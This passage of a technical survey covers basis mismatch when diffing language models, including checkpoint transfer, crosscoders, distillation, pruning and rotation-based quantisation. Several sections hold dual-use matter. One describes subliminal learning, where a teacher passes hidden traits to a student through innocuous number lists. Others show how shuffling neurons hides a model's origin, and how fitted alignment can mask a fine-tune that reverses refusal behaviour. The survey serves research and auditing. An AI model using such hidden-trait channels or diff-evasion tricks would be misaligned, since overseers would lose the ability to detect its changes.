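Linear connectivity also can't explain why these transfers help in only one direction. M3's vector raises M4 by 4.1 points and M5 by 4.8, but their vectors lower M3 by 1.8 and 0.4 points, respectively. The loss barrier and the distance between two models are the same in both directions. Basis mismatch would also hurt transfer both ways, since a vector written in M3's coordinates would be wrong for M4 and vice versa. The amount of training between the checkpoints doesn't explain the difference either. M3 and M4 are only 6,000 steps apart, whereas M1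 and M2 are 300,000 steps apart and each one's vector improves the other model.

Differences in ability are a better explanation. Stage 2 raised the GSM8K score from 24.4 to 64.5 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then added 36.0 points to M3 but only 11.2 to M4. M4's vector may therefore only refine skills that M3 doesn't have. Lin and colleagues make the related point that stronger models make better use of transferred fine-tuning.

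Another of their experiments supports this. They added the vectors from the complete post-training of the finished OLMo 2, a model that has been through stage 2, to M3. The final vector raised M3's IFEval score by 52.6 points, from 15.7 to 68.3, the same gain that this post-training gives the finished model. On GSM8K, M3 gained 15.8 points and the finished model 18.1. A vector from after stage 2 can therefore work almost fully in a model from before it. This would be very hard to explain if stage 2 had moved the coordinates, so the failure of M4's and M5's mathematics vectors on M3 must have another cause.

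It is less clear why M1's and M2's vectors damage the stage 2 models. They may interfere by overwriting better methods that the later models have learned. M1's vector lowered M4's score on GSM8K from 64.5 to 27.5 but raised it from 11.6 to 19.2 on MATH500, a harder test. A scrambled vector would be unlikely to help on either test, although the unmodified checkpoints score so low on MATH500 that part of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. A slow rotation during stage 1 could also be the cause. It would make vectors less useful the further apart two checkpoints are, and M3 does gain more from M2's vector (15.4 points) than from M1's (7.6). Adding a shuffled copy of M1's vector to M5 would help separate the two explanations. If the shuffled copy did as much damage as the original, the damage would not depend on which neurons the vector changes.

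### What happens to features during pretraining

Crosscoders can follow features through pretraining because they learn a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000.

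Most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. In Pythia-160M, their directions before and after this point were nearly perpendicular. They kept turning slowly afterward, but at the end of training their directions were still noticeably similar to those just after step 1,000. Subtracting activations between checkpoints on either side of the sharp turn would therefore mostly compare unrelated directions, while later checkpoints share at least part of their basis.

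Once formed, most features also stayed present in over 60% of the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues sampled early training heavily, so only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, come from step 1,000 or later. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and is present in over 60% of all 32 must therefore be present in nearly all the later ones.

The slow turning is basis mismatch if all the features turned together, but a real change in the representation if they turned differently. An average over features can't distinguish the two cases, but the rotation test suggested above for Chaudhari and colleagues' crosscoder could.

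Some features change their function during pretraining, whether or not the coordinates change. *Crosscoding Through Time* compared checkpoints of three models, each with about a billion parameters, by measuring how much removing a feature hurts subject–verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, one feature that responds to prepositions mattered almost only at the last of three checkpoints, after 286 billion tokens. Another, for words containing "-ans", mattered most at the first checkpoint and less later. Rotating a checkpoint's residual stream would not change these results, because the measure compares effects on the output rather than directions. In OLMo-1B, activations also kept changing between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly levelled off. A stable benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that activations have changed little.

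### A direct test of rotation

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a rotation between checkpoints. They studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every token. Using Pythia-1B's hidden states at step 1,000, they tested whether different readouts scored the correct verb above the incorrect one in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are".

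| Readout applied to the step 1,000 hidden states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From step 1,000 | 80.0% |
| From the end of training | 92.5% |
| From the end of training, rotated to match the one from step 1,000 | 56.6% |

The unrotated readout worked and the rotated one failed, the opposite of what should have happened if the last 142,000 steps had rotated the final hidden state. For this distinction, at least, the coordinates of the final hidden state stayed usable across more than 99% of pretraining.

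The test covers only 320 sentences, one grammatical distinction and the end of the network. The middle layers that Ge and colleagues examined could behave differently. He and colleagues also fitted the rotation to the readouts, whose content changed a lot during training, so a better correction may exist.

Swapping readouts can also produce false alarms. Doubling one of the final normalisation's gains (and, for LayerNorm, the bias for that coordinate) while halving the matching column of the readout leaves the model's output unchanged, but it changes the result when that readout is applied to another checkpoint's hidden states. A single faulty checkpoint can also look like a mismatch. He et al. decoded Pythia-1B's final hidden states with earlier readouts and found a loss of 1.93 with the readout from step 102,000, 4.06 with the one from step 116,000 and 1.78 with the one from step 130,000.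 Coordinates are unlikely to move away and come back, and they attribute the jump to an anomaly in that one released checkpoint.

### Which kinds of further training are riskier?

Training on more tokens gives the weights more time to drift, including through rotations inside attention heads that no conserved quantity prevents. The further training that produced the Chinese and Estonian models was short. Meta pretrained LLaMA 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, and the further training added well under 1% to each. Transfer might weaken with much longer training. In OLMo 2's stage 1, M1's vector gave M3, 629,000 steps later, only 21% of the benefit of M3's own fine-tuning, though Lin and colleagues did not check whether a rotation or permutation was responsible. The test by He and colleagues covers a long run of ordinary pretraining, not a switch to new data.

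Restarting the learning rate is a separate risk. Pretraining normally ends at a low rate, and continued pretraining often raises it again. Huang and colleagues raised it to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and then lowered it gradually while training for 23,063 steps. By the same rough calculation as for fine-tuning, each weight could have moved by up to about 0.6, compared with 0.01 for the CLIP fine-tunes of Horoi and colleagues. Typical weights in such models are only a few hundredths in size, so the distance argument can't rule out a reordering here. The chat vector still worked, which suggests that the weights moved much less than that limit or moved in ways that kept the neurons in place. Huang and colleagues did not look for a rotation or permutation, and they had no run without a restart for comparison. To measure the effect directly, one could train two copies on the same text, one with a restart and one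 at a constant low rate, and then run weight matching between each copy and the original checkpoint.

Replacing the vocabulary causes a more obvious problem. Each token has its own row in the embedding matrix and in the readout, and row 17,000 may now belong to a different token. Subtracting one model's matrix from the other's row by row would then be meaningless. Fixing this doesn't require symmetry alignment. Because the tokens have names, one can match the rows for tokens that both vocabularies contain and leave out the rest.

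The layers between the embeddings and the readout are more likely to keep their coordinates. New embeddings begin training next to layers that already read particular coordinates, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn to write in those coordinates. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of case with Breeze-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained further in Traditional Chinese with a vocabulary of a different size. They added half of Mistral's chat vector to all the layers except the embeddings and the readout. The result scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own Instruct model, so the inner layers evidently remained compatible. Here too, they tested only the model's answers and did not measure whether the layers had been rotated or permuted.

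## Do distillation, pruning or rewritten weights bring basis mismatch back?

Distillation and pruning rarely bring basis mismatch back if the new model is compared with the weights it started from. A student trained on another model's answers stays in the coordinates of its own starting checkpoint, not its teacher's. A pruned model keeps some of its parent's neurons, though they are often renumbered. Rewriting the weights after training is more likely to cause a mismatch, because some compression methods rotate a finished model into new coordinates without changing its behaviour. Even two copies of the same model can then have coordinates that no longer match.

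### Why imitation doesn't pass on coordinates

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce either a teacher model's text or its next-token probabilities. Reordering the student's neurons doesn't change its outputs or the distillation loss, so the loss doesn't favor the teacher's neuron order.

For students that start from random weights, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, make this argument exact. Random initialisation treats all neurons alike, so every reordering of the starting weights θ₀ is equally likely. SGD and Adam also treat neurons alike. If A stands for the whole training run and P for a reordering, then

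A(Pθ₀) = P·A(θ₀).

The student is therefore equally likely to end up with any neuron order, whatever it learned from. Zhu and colleagues accordingly count two models with different random seeds as independent, even if one was distilled from the other.

| Student's starting point | Coordinates it ends up in | Direct comparison works with |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own checkpoint | The teacher's | The teacher and its other fine-tunes |
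| Another pretrained model | That model's | That model, but not the teacher |
| Random weights, trained on outputs | Its own | Neither |
| Random weights, trained on the teacher's activations | The teacher's, in the matched layers | The teacher, in those layers only |

Two versions of the chatbot Vicuna illustrate the second row. Both learned from conversations with ChatGPT, but version 1.1 started from the first LLaMA and version 1.5 from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues paired each version's MLP neurons with those of Llama 2 by weight similarity, then tested whether paired neurons tended to have the same position. The p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for version 1.5 and 0.16, consistent with chance, for version 1.1. The neuron order followed the starting weights, even though both versions had learned to imitate ChatGPT.

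The same test gives direct evidence about continued pretraining, which the chat-vector experiments tested only indirectly. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, and its neurons still matched Llama 2's by position with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. This doesn't mean that every neuron kept its place, because with 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers, an average rank correlation of less than 0.1 would be enough to produce such a p-value. Training on the same data does not create a match on its own. Two OLMo models trained on the same dataset from different seeds showed no match at any of four checkpoints, the last after 18 billion tokens.

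DeepSeek's distilled models also belong in the second row. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on answers written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. Each student should be compared with the checkpoint it started from, because a Qwen student and a Llama student have no common coordinates even though they have the same teacher. The earlier merging result fits this, since an equal blend of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat both models on school mathematics.

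### When the student matches activations

Some distillation methods also train the student's activations to match the teacher's. Reordering or rotating the student's activations then changes the loss. If the teacher and student are the two orderings of the two-neuron network, the loss on outputs is 0, but at x = 2 the squared difference between their activations is 8. Training will push the student towards the teacher's order.

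Whether this imposes the teacher's coordinates depends on how the method compares the activations. If the two models have different widths, developers usually learn a matrix W along with the student and minimise

‖W·h_student − h_teacher‖².

Rotating the student's activations no longer matters, because W can undo the rotation, so the student's coordinates can again differ from the teacher's. If the student instead starts with a frozen copy of the teacher's readout, its final hidden states can end up in the teacher's coordinates. Matching the teacher's output scores through the same readout generally forces those hidden states to match too, even though the loss compares only outputs.

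Matching one set of activations also leaves the basis of the others unconstrained. Zhu and colleagues replaced each MLP layer of Vicuna 1.5 in turn with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide, and trained it to reproduce the old layer's output vectors. These vectors go into the residual stream, so the new layer's outputs had to use the old residual coordinates, but its hidden neurons could be in any order.

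They then aligned the new layer's neurons with Llama 2's twice, once using activations from the gate branch of the MLP and once using activations from the other branch. In all 32 layers, the two alignments agreed far more than expected by chance. The new layers had evidently relearned many of the old neurons in new positions. Comparing residual streams would still be valid for such a model, but comparing MLP neurons by index would not.

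### Subliminal learning

A student that starts from its teacher's checkpoint can acquire traits that its training data don't appear to contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the procedure that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

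Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. They also gave a theoretical reason, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise: imitating the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. To see why, suppose the teacher has weights θ₀ + ετ, where ε is small, and the student starts at θ₀. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJτ. A gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

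Δ = ηε·E[JᵀJ]τ, so that τ·Δ = ηε·E‖Jτ‖² ≥ 0.

Whatever the inputs, the step never points away from the teacher's change τ, and it has a positive component along τ if that change affects the outputs on those inputs. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, J is different and the argument no longer applies.

Subliminal learning therefore shows that shared starting weights matter, but it doesn't test whether coordinates match. If we reordered the student's neurons before training, the same equation as before shows that we would get a reordered copy of the same student, with the same preference for cats. The student is trained only on numbers, which contain no information about either model's neuron order. When a trait fails to pass between two models, they must differ by more than their coordinates.

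In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average shift that the instruction caused in the teacher's residual stream and the average shift that fine-tuning caused in the student's. The two shifts grew steadily more similar in direction during training, while the shift in a control student trained on ordinary numbers stayed at a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the teacher's. Undoing the student's shift along its learned direction removed over half of its new preference. If distillation had moved the student's residual coordinates, the two directions would not have lined up without a fitted map.

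They also tested why the effect seldom passes between models. They found directions for ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, then checked whether adding a model's own direction helped it predict numbers the other model had written with the same trait. Adding OLMo's directions to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Each model used a direction from its own coordinates, so basis mismatch can't explain the failure. The same preference affects unrelated numbers differently in the two models.

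Tang and colleagues separated the effect of shared starting weights from that of shared training data. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The gains in this table are medians among those students, in percentage points:

| What teacher and student share | Pythia, share of students | Pythia, gain | OLMo, share of students | OLMo, gain |
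|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Only the random starting weights | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Only the data order (Pythia) or corpus (OLMo) | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

The finished checkpoint matters much more than the random weights that came before pretraining. Frankle and colleagues similarly found that copies split at step 0 end up with a barrier between them. Sharing only the random weights gave a clear advantage in Pythia but none in OLMo. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. Even a shared checkpoint gave no consistent advantage in that setting, so shared weights are not strictly necessary.

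One reason may be that some of the signal is as simple as how often each number appears. In Pythia, when teacher and student shared a checkpoint, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's produced 40 to 92% of the usual effect. In OLMo, they produced only 5 to 36%.

The advantage of a shared checkpoint is large in bigger models too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher was trained to count letters, and a student with the same Qwen base gained some of this skill from the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student given the teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its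 control.

A failed transfer is weak evidence that two models have different origins, because the effect is fragile even between identical models. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and Blank and colleagues found the same. But Tang and colleagues produced it by fully fine-tuning a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential.

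### Pruned models keep their parent's neurons

Pruning removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller or faster. Structured pruning removes whole layers, neurons or residual coordinates. The remaining parts keep their function, but their indices may change.

Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every MLP layer of one model with every MLP layer of the other and identified which 28 of the parent's 32 layers were kept. Within the first layer, they also identified which 8,192 of the parent's 14,336 hidden neurons were most likely kept. These neurons were spread throughout the parent's layer, not just in its first 8,192 positions. The matches were still detectable after whatever training Meta gave the smaller model.

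Comparing neurons by position would therefore fail even though they have clear counterparts. If pruning kept the surviving neurons evenly spaced and in order, neuron 4,000 in the smaller model would correspond to roughly neuron 7,000 in the parent. Matching recovers this correspondence, and no rotation is necessary as long as pruning selected neurons without mixing them. Using the parent's residual-stream SAE on the smaller model first requires finding out which coordinates remain, because the smaller model's residual stream is narrower.

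Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves every neuron in place. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested whether SAEs trained on unpruned Gemma models still worked after the models were pruned. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also considers how active each weight's input is.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Variance the original SAE leaves unexplained |
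|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 64 | 1.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | over 1,000,000 | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 410 | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 489 | 28.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 904 | 37.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 303,290 | 53.3% |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable after moderate pruning with Wanda. The Gemma 2 results with 30% of weights removed support this. The Gemma 3 results mainly show that an SAE can reconstruct the activations of a model that no longer works. With a perplexity of 34,020, the pruned Gemma 3 can barely predict text, yet the SAE still explains almost 98% of the variance. A few very large activations may account for most of that variance, since the SAE explains 99% of it in the unpruned model with only about 11 active features per token. Good reconstruction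 suggests that the main coordinates survived, but not that the features still serve the same function.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and compared their features with those of SAEs trained on the unpruned ones. After light pruning, 50 to 80% of features had a close match, but two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds matched on fewer than 4%. They take this gap as evidence that the match rates reflect real effects of pruning. But their comparisons of pruned and unpruned models appear to use the same SAE seed on both sides. The rule about starting weights applies to SAEs too, so some of the higher match rate probably comes from the shared seed. Training the second SAE from a different seed would show how much.

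### Rewriting a model after training

Training rarely moves a model's weights far along a weight-space symmetry, but a short program can do so in seconds. People most often do this for quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A few very large activations make quantisation difficult because they stretch the range that the available values must cover.

Rotation spreads these outliers over many coordinates. For example, rounding the activation (8, 0.4) to 4 bits, with a step size of one-seventh of its largest entry, turns the 0.4 into 0. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees (with a reflection) first gives about (5.94, 5.37). Rounding that the same way and rotating back gives about (7.8, 0.6), which keeps the small entry nonzero but changes its value.

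*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) applies this idea to a whole transformer. It folds the normalisation gains into the next weights, then applies a random rotation Q to the residual stream, which changes it from X to XQ. The output stays the same until rounding begins. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) learns the rotation instead, because quantised models were up to 13 points more accurate with some random rotations than with others. It also rotates the value coordinates inside each attention head. Both rotations merge into the existing weights, so the new model has the same architecture and number of parameters as the old one.

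This is full basis mismatch. In the small example, subtracting the rotated activation from the original gives about (2.06, −4.97), even though both represent the same content. Two quantised copies of one model would also have mismatched bases if their developers used different rotations.

If one knows Q, multiplying the rotated activations by Qᵀ restores the original coordinates, apart from rounding error. If the developer did not publish Q, one can estimate it by running the same text through both copies. Models fine-tuned from the rotated checkpoint start with a shared basis, so they can be compared with each other as usual.

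Folding the gains by itself causes a milder problem. If a coordinate has a gain of 2, folding sets the gain to 1 and doubles the weights that read that coordinate. The residual stream doesn't change, but if only one model is folded, subtracting the two models' weights shows differences in every matrix that reads from the stream. Folding both models before subtracting removes these differences.

Someone could also reorder neurons or heads on purpose, for example to hide that a model came from someone else's weights. Zhu and colleagues note that shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning defeats their simple test, which looks for matches by position. Their other test aligns the neurons' gates and their other branches separately, and it still works because any shuffle must move the two together. The simple test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B, so nobody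 had shuffled its neurons.

### Crosscoders for unrelated models

A crosscoder can compare two models that share no basis, because it learns a separate direction in each model for every shared feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model trained on R1's answers. Because the models split text into different tokens, Jiralerspong and Bricken first matched runs of tokens that decode to the same characters and kept the activation at the end of each run. This worked for over 99% of the texts they checked.

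Their version reserves 5% of the features for each model and shares the other 90%. To test the shared features, they took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the matching Qwen directions. Adding the combined direction to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. The crosscoder had therefore learned a usable translation between the two models' coordinates. In artificial data, it also recovered concepts specific to one model after a random linear map and shift had scrambled the other model's coordinates.

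Jiralerspong and Bricken used the reserved features to find some real differences in behaviour. One Qwen feature controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions on sensitive topics, and a GPT-OSS feature controlled refusals over copyright. They found a similar political feature in the DeepSeek student. Since that student started from a Qwen3 8B checkpoint, one could check whether its feature points in the same direction as Qwen's, but they did not report doing so.

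Most of the features assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference. The design forces these features to have no direction in the other model, so their assignment is not evidence that the other model lacks them. Jiralerspong and Bricken separately fitted a linear map between the two models and tested whether a feature's effect carried over. Even if the effect does not carry over, the other model may have the same concept in a different form. The results also depend on the random seed. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with different seeds, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

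Settings that work for fine-tunes may not work for unrelated models. Chaudhari and colleagues forced some features to have the same direction in their dense and mixture-of-experts models. They needed to set the sparsity penalty on these features to about 0.7 times the penalty on the others, while earlier work on fine-tunes had used 0.1 to 0.2 times. Basis mismatch could be part of the reason for the difference.

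In preliminary tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that their method worked poorly when comparing a base model with its own fine-tune, because it produced pairs of mirrored features. A method that works for models with unrelated coordinates is therefore not necessarily safer for models that share them.

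## How can one tell whether a given pair of models needs alignment?

Four checks, in order of increasing effort, usually settle the question: finding out where both models came from, comparing their weights, matching their neurons, and fitting a rotation between their residual streams. If the weights are close and nearly every neuron's best match is the neuron at the same position in the other model, the models need no alignment. Fitting a rotation is mainly useful when those checks fail. Otherwise, a flexible fit can remove a real difference between the models. Researchers have published the individual checks, mostly for tracing where a model came from or for merging, but running them in this order before a diff is a suggestion, not established practice.

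### Lineage and file format

The model card and configuration file usually name the starting checkpoint. If two models started from the same checkpoint and have had only ordinary training since, they probably share a basis. Documentation can be missing or wrong, so the next checks are still worth running.

Two models can be mismatched because of their file formats rather than their training. For example, Meta's original Llama files and the Hugging Face versions list the query and key coordinates in different orders, because the two codebases pair coordinates differently for rotary encoding. Subtracting one file from the other would show large differences in the query and key matrices and none elsewhere. Converting both files to the same format removes these differences.

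The normalisation gains can also reveal a rewritten model. If every gain in one file is exactly 1, someone has probably folded the gains into the next weights, which is the usual first step in rotating a model. But ordinary-looking gains don't rule out a rotation. Zhu and colleagues show that one can rotate a Llama model and then give it any nonzero gains, as long as the next weight matrices compensate.

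### Weight distance and cosine

The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between each pair of corresponding weight matrices, treating each matrix as one long vector. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a similar comparison between four public chat or instruction-tuned models and their bases. Shuffling the fine-tuned model's MLP neurons lowered the cosine by 0.93 to 0.99, so the cosine must have been at least that high before shuffling. Two pairs of independently trained models scored only 0.09 and 0.16.

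A cosine above 0.9 in every matrix rules out a wholesale reordering or a random rotation, but not a small rotation, such as 20 degrees in every plane.

A low cosine could come from reordering, rotation, heavy training or unrelated origins. Thakur and Khoury's own method helps separate these. It multiplies each MLP's output matrix by its input matrix, which cancels any reordering P of the neurons between them:

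(W_out·Pᵀ)(P·W_in) = W_out·W_in.

If the separate matrices look unrelated but their products agree, the neurons are probably in a different order. Thakur and Khoury compared other models' products with Llama 2 7B's, after removing a component that all trained models tend to share. The chat version scored 0.995, CodeLlama scored 0.336, and seven independently trained models scored below 0.001. CodeLlama had far more additional training than the chat version, but Zhu and colleagues' position test still found its neurons in Llama 2's order. Further training alone can therefore produce a middling score. Rotating the residual stream also changes the products, so a low score doesn't prove that two models are unrelated.

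Plain distance is harder to interpret than cosine because it has no natural scale. Zhu and colleagues provide a scale by randomly reordering one model's MLP neurons and residual coordinates 99 times and measuring the distance each time. If the original order gives a smaller distance than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. All 69 related pairs among their 21 Llama-type models passed this test.

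### Neuron matching

Weight matching can pair the neurons in each MLP layer of one model with those in the other, and one can count how many are paired with the neuron at the same index. A random pairing gives one such match per layer on average, whatever the layer's width. If 10,500 of 11,008 neurons match, the two models clearly still share a neuron order. The count is more useful than a p-value, which can be tiny even when most neurons have moved.

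Each layer needs its own count, because two models can share only some of their parts. Zhu and colleagues compared the first layer of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model, with that of Mistral-7B. The query matrices matched by position with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁰, while two of the MLP matrices showed no match.

When weight matching fails, repeating it with the neurons' activations on the same text shows which coordinates moved. A rotation of the residual stream changes every neuron's incoming weights but not its activations, whereas reordering the neurons changes the order of both. The symmetries predict these patterns:

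| Pair | Weight cosine | Self-matches by weights | Self-matches by activations | Gain from a fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune and its base | high | nearly all | nearly all | little or none |
| Same, with MLP neurons shuffled | low in the MLPs only | about one per layer | about one per layer | little or none |
| Same, with the residual stream rotated | near zero almost everywhere | about one per layer | nearly all | large |
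| Independently trained models | low | about one per layer | about one per layer | partial |

Neither kind of MLP matching tests the coordinates inside attention heads. A comparison of value vectors would need its own check.

### Fitting a rotation

The last check asks whether rotating one model's residual stream brings it closer to the other's. Let X contain the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer, with one row per token, and let Y contain the base model's activations on the same tokens. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection R that minimises

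‖XR − Y‖².

The singular value decomposition gives the exact answer:

XᵀY = UΣVᵀ,  R = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose the base activations are (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the other model has the same activations turned by 90 degrees, (0, 3) and (−1, 0). Then XᵀY has rows (0, −1) and (9, 0), and its singular values are 9 and 1. Replacing both with 1 gives R, whose rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the turned activations by R restores (3, 0) and (0, 1).

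On the tokens used for fitting, R cannot do worse than no rotation, because the identity is one of the options. The comparison therefore has to use held-out text. Each document should go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set, since neighbouring tokens have related activations. Subtracting each model's average activation and leaving out the start-of-text token keeps a few huge values from dominating the fit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) takes similar precautions when fitting rotations between models' word vectors. It tests on words whose stems do not appear in the fitting set and includes a control fitted to shuffled pairs.

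If the fitted rotation does no better than the identity on held-out text, the residual streams need no alignment. A small improvement is ambiguous, because it could reflect either a slight rotation or a real change that resembles one. A large improvement suggests a mismatch but is not evidence of a common checkpoint. When Murphy and Brostow compared language models from different families, a rotation recovered 92% of the steering effect that an unrestricted linear map achieved.

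Another test is to compare rotations fitted at different layers. Theus and colleagues' alignment method applies one rotation to the whole residual stream, so a rotation fitted at layer 10 should also help at layer 20. If each layer needs a different rotation, the models probably differ in more than their coordinates. This test follows from the symmetry but is not an established diagnostic.

The distance of the fitted rotation R from the identity is a poor guide to whether two models need alignment. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) fitted rotations between independently trained copies of Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 coordinates. Their distance from the identity matched that of a random rotation, √(2 × 512) = 32, to within 0.1%, but a rotation fitted to pure noise would be just as far away. Comparing SAE performance before and after the rotation gives better evidence.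 When one model's SAE was applied to another model, the explained variance was negative before the rotation and 85 to 99% afterwards. McCann also reports that rotations account for differences between checkpoints of a single training run, which is a reason to make this comparison even when two models share a lineage.

The error left after fitting an alignment can also be misleading. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned separately trained models for different languages and found that the leftover error at layer 8 was 79 to 93% as large as the target activations, yet had little effect on function. Most of the error lay in directions where the target model's activations barely vary. It is therefore useful to run the remaining layers on the aligned activations as well as measure their distance from the target.

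### A planted rotation

A deliberately rotated model shows what these checks should detect. Suppose a fine-tuned model has 4,096 residual coordinates and its activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the base model's. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate such a model without changing its output. After folding the normalisation gains, one draws a random orthogonal matrix Q and applies it to the residual stream, as QuaRot does.

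The model's answers stay the same, apart from rounding. Its activations change from h to hQ, and their cosine with the base activations falls from 0.98 to about 0, with a typical spread of 1/√4,096 = 0.016. For every token, the difference between the two activations is now about 1.41 times as long as either one. The weight cosines also fall to about 0.

Fitting Procrustes on enough text should give R ≈ Qᵀ and restore the held-out cosine to about 0.98. Since Q is known, one can also check directly that QR is close to the identity. It won't be exactly the identity, because the fit also adjusts for any part of the fine-tuning change that a rotation can approximate.

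In a similar published test, Zhu and colleagues rotated Llama 2 7B, reordered its neurons and changed its gains without changing its outputs. Their two position tests compared the modified model with the original and gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, no better than for an unrelated model. Their robust test, which aligns the neurons first, still detected the relationship.

Aligning the models with a rotation does not remove a real behavioural change. Suppose fine-tuning taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and its activations on those requests had a cosine of 0.7 with the base model's before Q was applied. Undoing Q restores the cosine to 0.7, not 0.98. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so if two prompts have perpendicular activations in one model and activations 45 degrees apart in the other, no rotation can make the activations for both prompts match across the models.

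### How alignment can hide a real change

Some real changes look like rotations. For example, a base model might represent harmful requests as (1, 0) and harmless ones as (0, 1), with later layers that refuse the first kind. If fine-tuning swaps the two representations but leaves the later layers alone, the model will answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. A fitted rotation would swap the representations back, so the aligned diff would show no change.

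One can expose this error by feeding the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model's later layers, once unchanged and once rotated, and comparing the results with the fine-tuned model's own output. In the planted case, only the rotated activations reproduce that output. In the swapped case, the unrotated activations do, and the rotated ones restore the base model's old behaviour. The test is less clear when fine-tuning has also changed the later layers. It extends what Brown and colleagues did with BERT, but using it to detect over-alignment is a proposal.

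It is uncertain how much real change a rotation could remove. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that fine-tuning mainly rotates the singular vectors of weight matrices rather than changing their singular values. If so, aligning each matrix separately could remove much of what the model learned.

A rotation can also fit noise. With 4,096 coordinates, it has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 free parameters. A rotation fitted to 100 pairs of random, unrelated vectors can align them with an average cosine of about 0.99, because the 100 vectors on each side are nearly perpendicular to one another. On a new pair, the cosine would be about zero. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same problem in practice. When they used least squares to try to undo a rotation, they also obtained a matrix that aligned independent models, for both weights and activations.

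Fitting an alignment can make a merge worse. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) merged only the residual-stream parameters of separately trained BERT models. The loss barrier was 4.95 without permutation and between 7.34 and 9.38 with fitted permutations. The worst result came from the method with the most freedom, which fitted separate permutations at points where the model needs one shared permutation.

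Signed permutations are a safer first choice than rotations because they have no continuous parameters that could fit noise. But they can't undo a general rotation, so if someone has rotated one of the models, the pair still needs a rotation fit. With either method, it is best to report the diff both with and without alignment. A difference that appears in both results doesn't depend on the alignment. One that disappears after alignment could be a coordinate change or a real change that the fit absorbed, and the later-layer test above can help decide which.

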